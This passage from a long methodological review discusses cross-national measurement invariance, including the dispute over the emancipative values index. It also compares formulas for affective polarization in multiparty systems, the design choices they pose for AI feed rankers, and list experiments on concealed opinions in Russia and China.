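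Alignment therefore suits data with a few large differences between countries, while the Bayesian method suits data with many small ones. When a survey has only three or four questions per attitude, it may be hard to tell from the data which pattern is present, so researchers partly have to guess when they choose a method. They can also drop the worldwide comparison and look for groups of countries, such as those in one region, whose loadings and intercepts agree.

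Item response models can be used in a similar way for questions with a few fixed answers, such as "agree" and "disagree". They predict the probability of each answer from the attitude. A question's difficulty, meaning how strong the attitude must be before a person is likely to agree, corresponds to the intercept, and its discrimination corresponds to the loading. To look for differential item functioning, researchers check whether country still predicts the answers of people with the same estimated attitude. A constant gap between countries suggests that the question's difficulty differs, while a gap that changes with the strength of the attitude suggests that its discrimination differs. Because the estimated attitude comes from the same questionnaire, this check also cannot detect a bias shared by all the questions.

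Anchoring vignettes add information from outside the attitude questions by asking respondents to rate an invented person on the same scale they use for themselves. A vignette might read, "Maria is polite to neighbours who vote for another party, but she would never invite them home." If people in one country typically rate Maria's hostility at 2 and people in another rate it at 3, the two groups are using the numbers differently. Someone who rates their own hostility at 3 is more hostile than Maria if they live in the first country, but about as hostile as her if they live in the second.

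In principle, vignettes can reveal a bias that affects the whole questionnaire, but they work only if respondents all understand the description in the same way and judge themselves by the standard they apply to Maria. A respondent who fears the authorities may rate Maria honestly and still lie about themselves. This vignette also assumes that the neighbours have more than one party to vote for.

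### The emancipative values index

The sharpest dispute about these tests concerns an index of political values built by the political scientist Christian Welzel. The emancipative values index is meant to capture how strongly people claim authority over their own lives and how far they grant it equally to others. It uses twelve questions from the World Values Survey, a series of surveys in about a hundred countries, and groups them into four components:

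- Autonomy: whether people consider independence and imagination, but not obedience, important qualities in a child.
- Choice: how acceptable they find divorce, abortion and homosexuality.
- Equality: whether they reject the ideas that education matters more for boys, that men have a prior right to scarce jobs and that men make better political leaders.
- Voice: how much priority they give to free speech and to having more say in government, at work and in their communities.

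Sokolov tested the index across the ten cultural zones into which Welzel divides the world. It failed at the configural level, the weakest level of comparability. In every zone, at least one question had a loading that was below .30, statistically insignificant or negative. For some zones the software could not fit the model until Sokolov removed questions, and he had to remove the one about free speech in five zones. The question format may explain part of the failure, since the autonomy and voice questions ask respondents to choose or rank items from a list, which ordinary factor analysis handles poorly. But the equality component also failed, and it uses ordinary agree-or-disagree statements.

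Choice was the only attitude with high loadings in all ten zones, but it failed the standard test for metric and scalar invariance by a wide margin. The CFI fell from 1.000 for the configural model to .911 when loadings were held equal across zones, and to .557 when intercepts were too. The usual limit is a drop of .01. A model with one attitude and three questions has enough free parameters to fit any such data exactly, so the initial CFI of 1.000 isn't evidence of quality.

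Choice did better on the approximate Bayesian test. It passed across the ten zones with a prior variance of 0.01, although that result depended on which question Sokolov used to fix the scale. He then compared individual countries with a prior variance of 0.05, which allows differences of about 0.44 either way, and the measure passed in four of the six survey waves. The sixth wave, from 2010 to 2014, passed clearly once he let the question about homosexuality vary more freely. The fourth wave passed only after he left out Algeria, Bangladesh, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. His article's summary, that choice is comparable across all the countries surveyed, slightly overstates these results.

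The countries that fitted worst in the two problem waves all have Muslim majorities. In most of them, acceptance of homosexuality was only weakly related to acceptance of divorce and abortion. Sokolov argues that Islamic law treats homosexual acts as a crime but permits abortion and divorce in some circumstances, so people there don't see the three as parts of one freedom. If so, the test failed because people in these countries think about sexual freedom differently, and a better translation would not change that.

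### Does failing the test matter?

Sokolov concluded that researchers should not use the full index to compare countries. Welzel and his co-author Ronald Inglehart had already rejected this kind of criticism. Responding to another critic in *Christian Welzel addresses my criticism*, Welzel (2016) complained that scholars preoccupied with internal coherence throw out constructs that have "powerful 'external linkages'" with the things they should be related to.

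His side first argues that the factor model is wrong for such an index. That model is reflective: it treats the answers as effects of one underlying attitude, so the answers should correlate. In a formative index, the parts define the construct and need not correlate. Bratt gives the example of alcohol consumption, where a researcher can add up units of beer and wine whether or not beer drinkers also drink wine. Similarly, a society might count as more emancipated if its combined score on autonomy, choice, equality and voice is higher, even if the individuals who value one do not value the others.

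The second argument, made by Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues in *Non-invariance?* (2023, first published in 2021), is that tests often fail because answer scales have a top and a bottom, which can limit how strongly answers correlate. Suppose half of the people in one country accept divorce and half accept homosexuality. The correlation between the two answers can be as high as 1. In another country, half accept divorce but only 5 percent accept homosexuality. The correlation there cannot exceed about .23, even if everyone who accepts homosexuality also accepts divorce. The loadings would differ between the countries even though everyone understood the questions the same way.

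This is a strong point, and it could explain part of Sokolov's result in Muslim-majority countries, where very few people accept homosexuality. Some models for ordered answers reduce the problem. But the software Sokolov used for the Bayesian test treated the answers as continuous and normally distributed, though he notes that in most countries the answers were heavily skewed or had several peaks.

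The third argument is that the index works. According to Sokolov, Welzel and Inglehart argued that random errors in individual answers cancel out in national averages, and that their value measures explain 60 to 80 percent of the variation in development, cultural legacies and institutional performance across about 100 countries. Welzel and colleagues add that non-invariance does not affect how such an index relates to other variables.

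Bart Meuleman and co-authors firmly defended invariance testing in response. According to Bratt, they used empirical examples to show that a measure can be biased even when it has the relationships a theory predicts. Fischer and colleagues (2023) were more conciliatory in *Evidence of Validity Does not Rule out Systematic Bias*. They agreed that factor analysis can mislead when the data violate its assumptions, but they presented evidence that bias can affect the relationships used to validate a measure. This evidence came from simulations, research on intelligence and response styles, and the choice questions themselves.

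If people everywhere valued free speech equally, but those living under dictatorships were afraid to tell an interviewer so, national scores for valuing free speech would predict democracy very well. The prediction would come entirely from the bias, and averaging over more respondents would only make the false pattern clearer.

Sokolov makes the same point formally by splitting the error in an answer into a personal part, which averages out across respondents, and a national part, which remains in the country's average. In one of his examples, two populations are equally favourable toward something, with a true average of about 3.5 on a four-point scale. If people in one country prefer extreme answers and people in the other prefer moderate ones, the first country's measured average approaches 4 and the second's approaches 3.

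National errors can also inflate correlations between countries. Welzel and Inglehart found that choice and voice correlate at .22 among individuals but at .62 among countries, and they considered the higher figure more reliable. Sokolov simulated 100,000 people in 100 countries, with two attitudes that correlated at .25. When he added national errors that tended to affect both attitudes in the same direction, the correlation between country means rose to .55 on average.

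The simulation shows that bias could produce most of the gap, but its setup makes that result more likely. Sokolov assigned people to countries at random, so the countries' true averages had a standard deviation of only about 0.03, while the errors he added had a standard deviation of 0.04. Real countries differ far more than that in their acceptance of divorce or abortion, so errors of the same size would matter less. When he made the errors a quarter as big, the correlation rose by only about 20 percent.

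His test on real data found a modest bias. Earlier research had shown that people in countries with higher scores on choice are less willing to fight for their country in a war. The correlation was −.499 with simple averages and −.443 after the Bayesian correction, so the relationship remained, but simple averages had overstated it by about 13 percent.

Sokolov's more damaging finding for the full index is that its predictive power doesn't show that all its parts belong in it. The index accounted for 68.5 percent of the variation in a measure of effective democracy across 60 countries. Choice and equality alone accounted for 66.1 percent, and voice added nothing significant once either of them was in the model. In another simulation, he built an index from three components, one of which lowered the outcome while the other two raised it. The combined index still predicted the outcome well,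 so a researcher who looked only at the prediction would have missed the component that lowered it.

In *Against the Mainstream*, Welzel, Kruse and Brunkert (2023) responded to both sets of critics by restating, with a mathematical proof, that differences in averages on closed scales are enough to produce non-invariance. The proof weakens the case for concluding from a failed test that respondents misunderstood the question. It does not answer the objection about fear of the interviewer, because a test may not detect the errors that fear causes. Bratt points out, however, that Meuleman and co-authors rejected simple averages because of evidence about individuals' scores and did not address the argument that national averages behave differently.

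### Evidence since 2025

Bratt has since compared the two approaches using questions about social and political trust from 11 rounds of the European Social Survey, with 546,954 respondents in 39 countries. Country averages of the raw answers were practically indistinguishable from scores that corrected for non-invariance, although the raw averages can make the estimates look more precise than they are. Sokolov had found somewhat lower agreement for the choice questions worldwide. Simple and corrected averages correlated at between .905 and .935 in three of the four waves he compared, and at .817 in wave 4.

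For a rough ranking of countries, a failed test often matters less than the textbook rule implies. But close agreement between raw and corrected scores cannot rule out a bias common to all the questions, because both kinds of score come from the same answers. A study's conclusions also often depend on which composite index the researchers picked, as the economist Millimet and his co-authors showed using simulations and data from the 2024 American election.

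Psychologists are now having the same argument. Kusano and colleagues (2025), in *The mismeasure of culture*, trace invariance testing to concerns about fairness in high-stakes decisions about individuals and consider it a poor fit for most comparisons of cultures. In a related talk with the same title, the speaker argued that a cultural construct need not be invariant if it has external validity at the group level. A commentary titled *The mismeasure of comparability* agrees that researchers should not have to establish invariance before comparing cultures, but questions whether correlating countries' scores with outside indices is an adequate substitute.

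The eight survey variables behind some AI systems that rank posts resemble Welzel's index in combining attitudes that need not rise and fall together. A researcher could defend using the set to describe countries by showing that it predicts something outside the survey, such as political violence or whether losing parties accept election results. But a feed acts on individual users, and a correlation between national averages would not show that a two-point change in a user's answers means the same thing in Brazil as in the United States.

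## Does affective polarization fit countries with more than two parties?

In the United States, researchers can calculate affective polarization with a single subtraction, because most voters have one party and one rival party. *This is not US* (Russo, Turkenburg and colleagues, 2023) cites an estimate that 85 to 90 percent of American voters identify with or feel close to the Democrats or the Republicans. In a country with seven parties, researchers must first decide which parties make up a voter's own side. Researchers who make different but reasonable decisions can reach opposite conclusions about which of two voters is more polarized.

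### Voters with several parties or none

Suppose a voter rates both the Social Democrats and the Greens at 8 out of 10. If a researcher treats the Social Democrats as the voter's own party and the Greens as the other party, the gap between the ratings is zero. If the other party is instead one the voter loathes, the gap might be 7. Wagner's 2024 review, *Affective polarization in Europe*, notes that Europeans can identify with more than one party. *Puzzles in affective polarization research*, by Kekkonen, Suuronen and colleagues, also examines this possibility. Many other Europeans identify with no party, and their number has generally grown.

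Voters often sort parties into a few camps, which political scientists call affective blocs. Supporters of left-wing parties that regularly govern together, for example, may see them as one large in-group, "the left", rather than rivals. Governing together also seems to create warmth between the parties' supporters. Wagner's review cites research by Will Horne and co-authors, who found that supporters of coalition partners like each other more than the parties' ideological closeness would predict. The warmth persists after the coalition ends, so which parties a voter sees as their own side depends partly on which have shared power in the past.

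Other voters strongly dislike one party but do not support any, so they have no warm rating to subtract the cold one from. Researchers call this pattern negative partisanship, and in Europe its target is often the radical right.

### Three formulas

Most comparative studies use the Comparative Study of Electoral Systems, a worldwide collection of election surveys in which people rate each party from 0 (strongly dislike) to 10 (strongly like). The political scientists Andres Reiljan and Markus Wagner devised the best-known ways to turn these ratings into a single score.

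Reiljan (2019), in *'Fear and loathing across party lines' (also) in Europe*, introduced an index that keeps the American idea of one own party. For each party, the researcher takes its supporters' average rating of their own party and subtracts their average rating of each other party. The researcher then averages these differences, giving more weight to parties with more votes, and finally averages the results for all the parties in the same way:

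*index = Σₙ vₙ × Σₘ [vₘ / (1 − vₙ)] × (Lₙ − Lₘ)*

Here *n* is the supporters' own party and *m* is each of the others in turn. *L* is the average rating that *n*'s supporters give a party, and *v* is a party's share of the vote. Dividing by 1 − vₙ makes the other parties' weights add up to 1.

Calculating the index requires a rule for deciding who supports which party. Reiljan originally counted people as supporters of a party if they said they identified with it. A later study of 40 democracies, *Patterns of Affective Polarization toward Parties and Leaders across the Democratic World* (Reiljan, Garzia and colleagues, 2024), assigned people to the party they had voted for, because party identification is very low in some regions, such as Central and Eastern Europe. Both rules exclude people who have no party.

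Wagner (2020), in *Affective polarization in multiparty systems*, proposed a measure that doesn't require an own party. It is the spread of a person's ratings around their average, with larger parties again counting for more:

*spread = √[Σₚ vₚ × (Lₚ − M)²]*

*L* is now one person's rating of party *p*, and *M* is that person's average rating across parties, weighted by each party's votes. Someone who rates every party the same scores zero, and someone who loves half the party system and hates the other half scores highest.

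Wagner also offered an alternative for researchers who think each person has one favourite. It replaces the average with the rating of the party the person likes most:

*distance = √[Σₚ vₚ × (Lₚ − Lmax)²]*

### Four parties and four voters

Suppose party A has 40 percent of the vote, B has 30, C has 20 and D has 10. B and C have often governed together. Nora and Tom both voted for B and rate it 9. Nora also gives 9 to C, and she gives 1 to A and D. Tom gives 1 to every party except B.

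Nora's average is 0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × 1 = 5, because the parties she likes have half the votes. Each of her ratings is 4 points from that average, so her spread is 4. Tom's average is 0.3 × 9 + 0.7 × 1 = 3.4. His rating of B is 5.6 above it and his other ratings are 2.4 below it, so his spread is √(0.3 × 5.6² + 0.7 × 2.4²), or about 3.7. By this measure, Nora is more polarized than Tom.

The distance formula reverses the order, with Tom now scoring higher than Nora. Parties with half the votes are 8 points below Nora's favourite, so her distance is √(0.5 × 8²), or about 5.7. For Tom, parties with 70 percent of the votes are 8 points below, so his distance is √(0.7 × 8²), or about 6.7. Reiljan's index describes countries, but the same calculation for one person gives Tom 8 and Nora about 5.7. Nora's score is lower because the index counts her warmth toward C as warmth toward a rival.

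Three more voters help show which ratings the formulas score highly. Ines gives 9 to the small party D and 1 to each of the others. Omar dislikes all four parties equally. Kate lives in a country where two parties split the vote evenly, and she gives 9 to one and 1 to the other.

| Voter | Ratings | Reiljan's calculation | Wagner's spread | Wagner's distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nora | B and C 9, A and D 1 | 5.7 | 4.0 | 5.7 |
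| Tom | B 9, the rest 1 | 8.0 | 3.7 | 6.7 |
| Ines | D 9, the rest 1 | 8.0 | 2.4 | 7.6 |
| Omar | All four 1 | Left out, no party | 0 | 0 |
| Kate | One party 9, the other 1 | 8.0 | 4.0 | 5.7 |

Kate, the American example, matches Nora on both of Wagner's measures and matches Tom and Ines on Reiljan's. Nora sees politics as a contest between two equal camps, while Tom and Ines are each loyal to one party. Researchers therefore have to decide whether the multiparty equivalent of an American partisan is someone loyal to one party or to one camp.

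The choice of measure can also change whether an intervention appears to work. Suppose a new feed makes Tom like C, a party he used to hate, as much as Nora does, and changes nothing else about him. His score falls from 8.0 to 5.7 on Reiljan's calculation and from 6.7 to 5.7 on the distance measure, but rises from 3.7 to 4.0 on the spread. The rise makes sense if the danger is a country divided into two equal camps, because Tom has joined one, but not if the aim is for people to dislike fewer of their fellow citizens.

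### Does the choice of formula matter in practice?

The choice between versions of Wagner's score seems to matter little for comparing countries. He calculated several versions using 166 surveys from 51 countries and found that they barely differed. Voters like Ines and Nora probably balance out to some extent within a country.

The choice of measure matters more when studying individuals. Kasper, Schumacher and Bakker (2025), in *Establishing the Construct and Predictive Validity of Brief Measures of Affective Polarization*, analysed a Dutch survey in which people rated all 13 parties in parliament. Without vote weights, polarization measured as spread had a correlation of .125 with satisfaction with democracy, while polarization measured as distance from the favourite party had a correlation of −.02. Researchers could therefore find a weak positive relationship or none in the same answers,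 depending on the measure they used. One possible reason is that people who like a single small party and reject the rest score high on distance and low on spread, and such people may well be unhappy with the system.

Measuring dislike alone gives a third answer. *Appraising Measurements of Affective Polarisation in Multiparty Systems* compares several measures among 2,174 people in Belgium and the Netherlands, surveyed in June 2020. People who felt more dislike toward their least-liked parties, or toward those parties' voters, were less satisfied with democracy, but people with a higher weighted spread were not. The spread had correlations of only .10 to .19 with the measures of dislike, so affective polarization and partisan animosity were nearly separate in this sample. This can happen because someone like Omar can dislike every party and still have a spread of zero.

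The two can also move in opposite directions over time. The same article points out that American polarization fell on Wagner's index between 2012 and 2016 even though hostility toward the other party grew, because Americans cooled even more toward their own party. The feed rankers that Stray and colleagues tested produced a milder version of this problem, because part of their effect was to cool users toward their own party.

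Even a wide gap between people's feelings toward their own party and toward other parties need not mean hatred. *Fear and Loathing?* reports a survey of 4,794 people in Denmark, Germany, Italy, Poland and the United Kingdom about fifteen emotions they might feel toward their own party's voters and other parties' voters. Fear was rare, anger was moderately common, and positive emotions were surprisingly common.

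### Parties and the people who vote for them

The standard question asks how people feel about parties, but affective polarization concerns how ordinary voters feel about each other. Researchers keep using the question because, according to Wagner's review, no other goes back far enough to show how these feelings have changed in Europe. Several studies have checked whether ratings of parties can substitute for ratings of people.

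Gidron, Sheffer and Mor (2022), in *Validating the feeling thermometer as a measure of partisan affect*, tested whether ratings of parties reflect feelings about their supporters, using a panel they surveyed repeatedly through Israel's 2019 and 2020 elections. Text analysis indicated that they do. People who rated a party low also tended to want more social distance from its supporters and to discriminate against them in economic games, in which players make decisions about money. The link to behaviour is valuable evidence, since answers to two similar survey questions may agree only because people try to be consistent.

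But Israel might be unusual. Tichelbaecker, Gidron and colleagues (2023) collected data in 10 countries with varied party systems for *What Do We Measure When We Measure Affective Polarization across Countries?* They found that feelings toward other parties correlated with feelings toward those parties' supporters, but more strongly in some countries than in others. A low rating for a party is therefore better evidence of hostility toward its supporters in some countries than in others, so comparing party ratings across countries can mislead even if everyone uses the 0–10 scale in the same way.

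Wagner's review reports a correlation of .66 in the Netherlands between ratings of parties and ratings of their supporters, about the same as in the United States. Ratings of parties thus account for a little under half of the variation in ratings of their supporters. The Belgian and Dutch comparison found a similar correlation, .68, between the weighted spread for parties and the weighted spread for their voters. People rated parties more harshly than they rated voters. According to the article, respondents tend to picture a party's politicians when they rate the party.

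Russo and colleagues asked 312 students at Maastricht University, from nine European nationalities, how they felt about the supporters of each party in their home country. The students gave almost the same answers whether the question was about liking, trust or warmth. Their answers about friendship or romance with a party's supporters were somewhat different, and correlated at about .63 with their answers about feelings. The students were much less bothered by having a supporter as an acquaintance than as a partner.

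The Belgian and Dutch study likewise found that asking about contact instead of feelings changed people's answers more than asking about voters instead of parties. It also suggests that the local party system shapes the answers. People in Wallonia, the French-speaking part of Belgium, wanted less social distance from supporters of parties they disliked than people in Flanders or the Netherlands did. This may be because Wallonia has no strong radical right party, but three party systems are too few to tell.

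### Choosing which parties to ask about

A questionnaire that covers all 13 Dutch parties takes time, and many respondents may never have thought about the smallest ones, so researchers often ask about only some of the parties. The Comparative Study of Electoral Systems covers at most nine parties per country.

Kasper and colleagues tested how much such a selection changes the result. Using the Dutch survey, they calculated the weighted spread for every possible combination of parties and compared each score with the one based on all 13. Across the 715 possible combinations of four parties, the correlation with the full score averaged .62 and ranged from .24 to .92. The best combination consisted of large parties from across the political spectrum, and the worst consisted of smaller parties with similar positions.

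A bad selection of parties can reverse a finding. People with a higher full score were slightly more satisfied with democracy (a correlation of .11), but with the worst four-party combination, more polarized people appeared less satisfied (−.23).

The published article, *Measuring affective polarization in multiparty systems*, repeats the test in 39 countries. It counts a smaller set of parties as enough if the resulting score correlates with the full score at .80 or higher. Three parties were often enough where the survey covered five or six, and four were more reliable where it covered seven to nine, provided the researchers chose large parties with different ideologies. This helps shorten a questionnaire, but the test takes the full score as the standard, so it can't show whether the full score measures the right thing. The article also warns that absolute levels of polarization may not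 be comparable when surveys in different countries or years cover different sets of parties.

### Correlated measures and comparable measures

These studies give researchers reason to trust party ratings within a country. They provide much less evidence that a score of 4 means the same thing in different countries, which requires measurement invariance.

None of these studies ran the usual invariance test, which checks whether factor loadings and intercepts are equal across countries. Gidron and colleagues studied only one country. Tichelbaecker and colleagues compared the strength of an association across countries, and Kasper and colleagues correlated short and long versions of a score. Russo and colleagues and the Belgian and Dutch study used factor analysis, the family of methods that includes the invariance test, but did not run the test itself.

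Russo and colleagues pooled answers from students of all nine nationalities. A model with a single underlying attitude fitted the data badly, with a root mean square error of approximation of .222, compared with the .08 they considered acceptable. The error fell to .086 after they separated feelings, close contact and distant contact, and dropped a question about seeing opponents as less than human. They found "little reason to worry" that the questions work very differently across countries. Their sample can't support a much stronger conclusion, because about a third of the students were German and only seven were British. Greek students' ratings were more than two points harsher than Belgian students' on the 0–10 scale, and without an invariance test nobody can tell how much of that difference comes from how the two groups use the scale.

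An invariance test needs the same questions in every country, but a question about a Dutch liberal party has no exact counterpart in Greece. Russo and colleagues and the Belgian and Dutch study both avoided this problem by analysing answers about whichever party each person liked least or felt furthest from. Asking several questions about that party in large samples from many countries would make a proper test possible, but it would cover only hostility toward that party, not feelings about the others.

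Even the feeling thermometer could be hard to translate. Russo and colleagues point out that Americans think of temperature in Fahrenheit and Europeans in Celsius, so 50 degrees is cool to an American but dangerously hot to a Belgian. They knew of no research on whether this difference changes people's answers.

Researchers have tested a related scale for invariance across countries, but it measures how strongly people identify with their own party, not how they feel about other parties. McMurtrie, Philipp and colleagues (2024), in *Development and Validation of the Affective Polarization Scale*, developed a longer scale covering social distance, aversion and incivility, using two American samples of 326 and 331 people. They left testing its invariance in other populations to future research. *Measuring affective polarization* (2026), a review in the December 2026 issue of *Political Psychology*,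 concludes that after nearly 15 years of research there is still significant uncertainty about how best to measure it.

### Is the United States unusual?

With that caution, the available scores suggest that American affective polarization is not especially high. On Wagner's spread, the United States ranks below most of the 51 countries, including Sweden and Ireland. The formula is unlikely to explain this low rank, because it tends to raise the American score. For a given gap between a person's highest and lowest ratings, an even split between two parties produces the largest possible spread.

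The average is low partly because Wagner included people who don't identify with a party. In the United States, they are far less polarized than people who do, and the gap is wider than in any other country he studied. The United States therefore looks more polarized when an index leaves out people without a party. The feed experiments by Jia and colleagues and by Piccardi and colleagues recruited only partisans, so their participants came from the more polarized group.

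The United States stands out more for its trend in affective polarization than for its level. It had the largest increase among the 12 OECD countries that the economists Boxell, Gentzkow and Shapiro studied, but according to Wagner's review, affective polarization fell in about as many of those countries as it rose. Later work found a similar mix in a larger group of countries. Internet access and social media spread through all these countries, so they can explain the American rise only in part, if at all. This is consistent with the experiments showing that a feed can shift feelings by a couple of degrees, but it suggests that other forces can easily outweigh an effect of that size.

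The same level of dislike may also have different consequences in daily life, depending on how often people meet their opponents. In the four-party country above, a person has a 70 percent chance of meeting someone who voted for a different party, compared with 50 percent in an evenly divided two-party country. A Dutch voter, for example, may dislike opponents less than an American does but meet them more often. *How warm are political interactions?* combines hostility and the chance of such meetings into a measure called affective fractionalization. Across countries, this measure correlates only moderately with affective polarization (.47), and the United States is the most prominent example of a country that is polarized but not fractionalized.

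### Naming an out-group

Researchers didn't need to settle any of this to use AI systems in the feed experiments, because in the United States a post that attacks Democrats or Republicans has an obvious target and opposing side. In a multiparty country, a developer would have to make several decisions first.

The hardest question is whether a reader's own side is a party or a bloc. For example, a supporter of party B might post, "C's ministers have betrayed renters again. Spineless liars, all of them." To a reader who sees C as a rival, this is ordinary partisan animosity. A reader who likes both parties may see an argument within her own camp. Giving each post one score for all readers means choosing one interpretation. Scoring it separately for each reader requires data or guesses about every reader's political loyalties, and a rule for readers who have none. The system also has to be updated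 as alliances change, because two parties that fought each other last year may now be in government together.

The developer must also decide whether attacks on politicians count as partisan animosity. Americans are unusual in being more polarized over party leaders than over parties. But Reiljan and colleagues found that leaders also matter relatively more in presidential systems, in countries with few parties and where governments perform badly. In Brazil, much of the division formed around Jair Bolsonaro. If the system counts attacks on leaders, it will demote a good deal of criticism of people in power, but excluding them may cause it to miss the main form of hostility in countries like Brazil.

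A third decision is how much weight to give small parties. The usual indices give them little, because hostility between large groups is thought to matter more to a society. A ranker that used the same weights would do little about abuse aimed at supporters of a party with 3 percent of the vote, even though they may be easier to intimidate. If the ranker ignored party size, many of its adjustments might target quarrels that few voters care about.

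A developer could avoid naming an out-group by demoting insults whoever they target, as one ranker in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge did in part. This would be simpler to use in many countries, but it would target incivility, which includes insults about football and leaves out polite contempt for another party's voters. The developer would still need to choose one of the formulas for affective polarization and measure it in each country to find out whether the change had reduced it.

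Finally, someone has to decide which hostility to reduce. Much of the animosity in European countries is between supporters of the radical right and everyone else. In Belgium, the other parties have refused to cooperate with the radical right, while some Dutch parties have worked with it. Wagner's review cites research suggesting that rejection of the radical right can strengthen support for democracy. A ranker that demoted all hostile posts about such a party could lower affective polarization while also hiding some warnings about a threat to democracy. A better index would not settle whether the benefit outweighs the harm.

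## What is there to measure where party competition is absent, weak or ethnic?

The thermometer gap and the formulas built on it use people's ratings of parties. In some countries those ratings are weak evidence of who dislikes whom. A regime may give its rivals no real chance of winning, parties may come and go too quickly for voters to form attachments, or a party may represent one ethnic or religious group. People in these countries can still be hostile to political opponents, but researchers must identify those opponents before measuring the hostility.

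### Supporters and opponents of a regime

Hungary shows how a dominant party can change who is hostile to whom. Fidesz took power in 2010 and then undermined the independence of the courts, the media and the universities. The parties against it ranged from greens and socialists to Jobbik, which came from the radical right. For *A new regime divide*, Gessler and Wunsch (2026) surveyed 2,000 Hungarians online in December 2021 and January 2022 and asked them to rate each party's supporters on an 11-point thermometer.

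More than half of opposition voters gave Fidesz the lowest possible rating, but only about 6 percent or fewer gave that rating to any opposition party other than their own. Between a quarter and 42 percent of Fidesz voters gave the lowest rating to each opposition party. Because Hungary's many parties formed two camps, an index such as Reiljan's, which treats every other party as a rival, would understate the hostility between them.

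Opposition voters who cared more about liberal democracy felt colder toward Fidesz supporters and warmer toward supporters of most opposition parties, though not those of Jobbik or the Socialists. Among Fidesz voters, caring about liberal democracy made almost no difference to these feelings.

The political scientists McCoy, Rahman and Somer use the term "pernicious polarization" for a society splitting into two mutually distrustful camps, which can cause democracy to erode or collapse. Gessler and Wunsch accept this but argue that dismantling democracy can also cause polarization. A government that dismantles democratic rules makes itself and its supporters unacceptable to people who value those rules, and the shared dislike may help a fragmented opposition unite. Their survey results fit this account but don't prove it. One survey can't show whether the hostility or the dismantling came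 first, and nearly all respondents said liberal democracy was important, so there was little variation in the measure. Hungary's electoral system also rewards parties that cooperate, which could explain some of the warmth within the opposition.

In other countries, the most consequential hostility is between groups that both oppose the regime. Nugent (2020), in *The Psychology of Repression and Polarization*, compares Egypt and Tunisia and argues that the way a regime represses its opponents shapes how they feel about each other. Egypt's rulers usually singled out one group, most often the Islamist Muslim Brotherhood, and tolerated or bought off others. Tunisia's rulers repressed Islamists and secularists alike. On Nugent's account, shared repression leads groups to discover what they have in common, while a group repressed alone turns inward.

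Nugent describes the results in an interview for Democracy Paradox's *Polarization, Democratization, and the Arab Spring Podcast #39* (2021). In Egypt, Brotherhood families did not marry outside the Brotherhood, and even the crowds in Tahrir Square during the 2011 uprising had Brotherhood and non-Brotherhood sections. In Tunisia, Islamist and secularist politicians had each other's phone numbers. Some had been in prison together, and both sides had signed agreements in 2003 and 2005 on what a democratic state might look like. Dislike and disagreement went together in both countries, and Nugent could not tell which came first.

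She also tested the idea in an experiment with 434 adults in Tunis in May 2016. Participants primed to think about targeted repression identified more strongly with their own group and became more polarized, while those primed to think about widespread repression became less polarized. A half-hour session only weakly resembles years in prison, but the experiment supports the direction of cause and effect that the two histories suggest.

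A 2010 survey of Egyptians with questions only about the regime's supporters and opponents would have missed the hostility among the opponents, which helped derail the transition after 2011. The Tunisian regime's opponents lacked this hostility, but that did not protect the country's democracy permanently. President Kais Saied suspended parliament in July 2021.

### Answers people are afraid to give

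In an authoritarian state, people may answer survey questions falsely because they fear repression, even when the questions cover the relevant political divide. Timur Kuran coined the term "preference falsification" for concealing political opinions in this way. It can distort any measure of hostility, because a person who loathes the ruling party's supporters may speak well of them to an interviewer.

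A list experiment lets people answer a sensitive question without revealing their answer. In *Is Putin’s popularity (still) real*, Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues (2023) describe one they ran in Russia in January 2015 with about 1,600 people. They randomly assigned respondents to see either a list of three politicians, Vladimir Zhirinovsky, Gennady Zyuganov and Sergei Mironov, or the same list plus Vladimir Putin. Respondents said how many of the politicians they supported, but not which ones.

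The first group supported 1.11 politicians on average and the second 1.92. Because people were randomly assigned to the lists, the two groups should have supported the first three politicians equally. The difference, 1.92 − 1.11 = 0.81, is therefore the estimated share of people who supported Putin, 81 percent. When interviewers asked directly, 86 percent said they supported him. The five-point gap was not statistically significant, so the experiment gave little sign that Russians were hiding their opposition.

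This protection is incomplete, because anyone who sees the longer list and answers "none" reveals that they don't support Putin. A frightened person might answer "one" instead. The researchers' PONARS Eurasia memo, *Is Putin's Popularity Real*, reports that 37 percent of those who saw Putin's name on this list answered "one". If all of them were lying, his support would fall to 44 percent. The researchers consider that implausible, since it would mean that nobody supported only Putin.

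Another error works in the opposite direction. People tend to undercount as a list gets longer, which makes the added person look less popular than he is. Researchers call this artificial deflation. To detect it, the team ran placebo experiments that added a name Russians had no obvious reason to lie about, mainly that of the Cuban leader Fidel Castro.

| Survey | Added name | Support when asked directly | Support estimated from lists | Gap in points |
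|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2015 | Putin | 86% | 81% | 5 |
| March 2015 | Castro | 60% | 51% | 9 |
| March 2021 | Putin | 63% | 40% and 44% (two lists) | 23 and 19 |
| March 2021 | Castro | 56% | 34% | 22 |
| June 2022 | Putin | 84% | 63% | 21 |
| June 2022 | Castro | 54% | 40% | 14 |

The gap for Castro, a placebo, was about as large as Putin's in 2021, and the gap for Leonid Brezhnev, a Soviet leader who died in 1982, was 22 points. Putin's gap is therefore not proof that about a fifth of Russians were pretending to support him. Russians had good reason to hide support for the opposition leader Alexei Navalny, whom the state had just jailed, yet the list estimate of his support was close to what people said openly. Frye and colleagues conclude that Putin was probably about as popular as the polls indicated, though they can't rule out some falsification.

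This changes how to read a similar experiment in China. For *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys*, Carter, Carter and Schick ran two online surveys in 2020 with about 2,000 people each. When asked directly, around 95 percent said they supported Xi Jinping's leadership, but the list experiments put his support at 65 to 70 percent. Across the researchers' questions, the list estimates of support for the regime averaged 28.5 points lower than the direct answers. The researchers treat the list estimates as an upper limit on real support, because respondents may still have feared online surveillance.

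Artificial deflation may have pushed the list estimates below real support. The Chinese lists used statements instead of names. When the Russian team tried lists of statements in June 2022, the gap was 29 points for Putin and 31 for Castro. The Chinese gap of 28.5 points is no larger than the Russian gap for Castro, a dead foreign leader, although the surveys differed in other ways.

Some of the Chinese evidence is harder to explain by deflation. Nearly 40 percent of respondents indicated through the lists that fear kept them from protesting. When asked directly, 64 percent said they would not protest, and only 8 percent of those gave fear as the reason. Deflation would have lowered the list figure, yet it was far higher than the direct one. Careless answers could still have raised it. If people picked numbers at random, those with three statements would average 1.5 and those with four would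 average 2, and the difference would imply 50 percent agreement with the added statement, whatever it said. Random answers therefore pull low estimates up and high ones down. But Carter and colleagues got much the same results after excluding inattentive respondents, so concealed fear seems likely to account for at least part of the gap between the list and direct figures.

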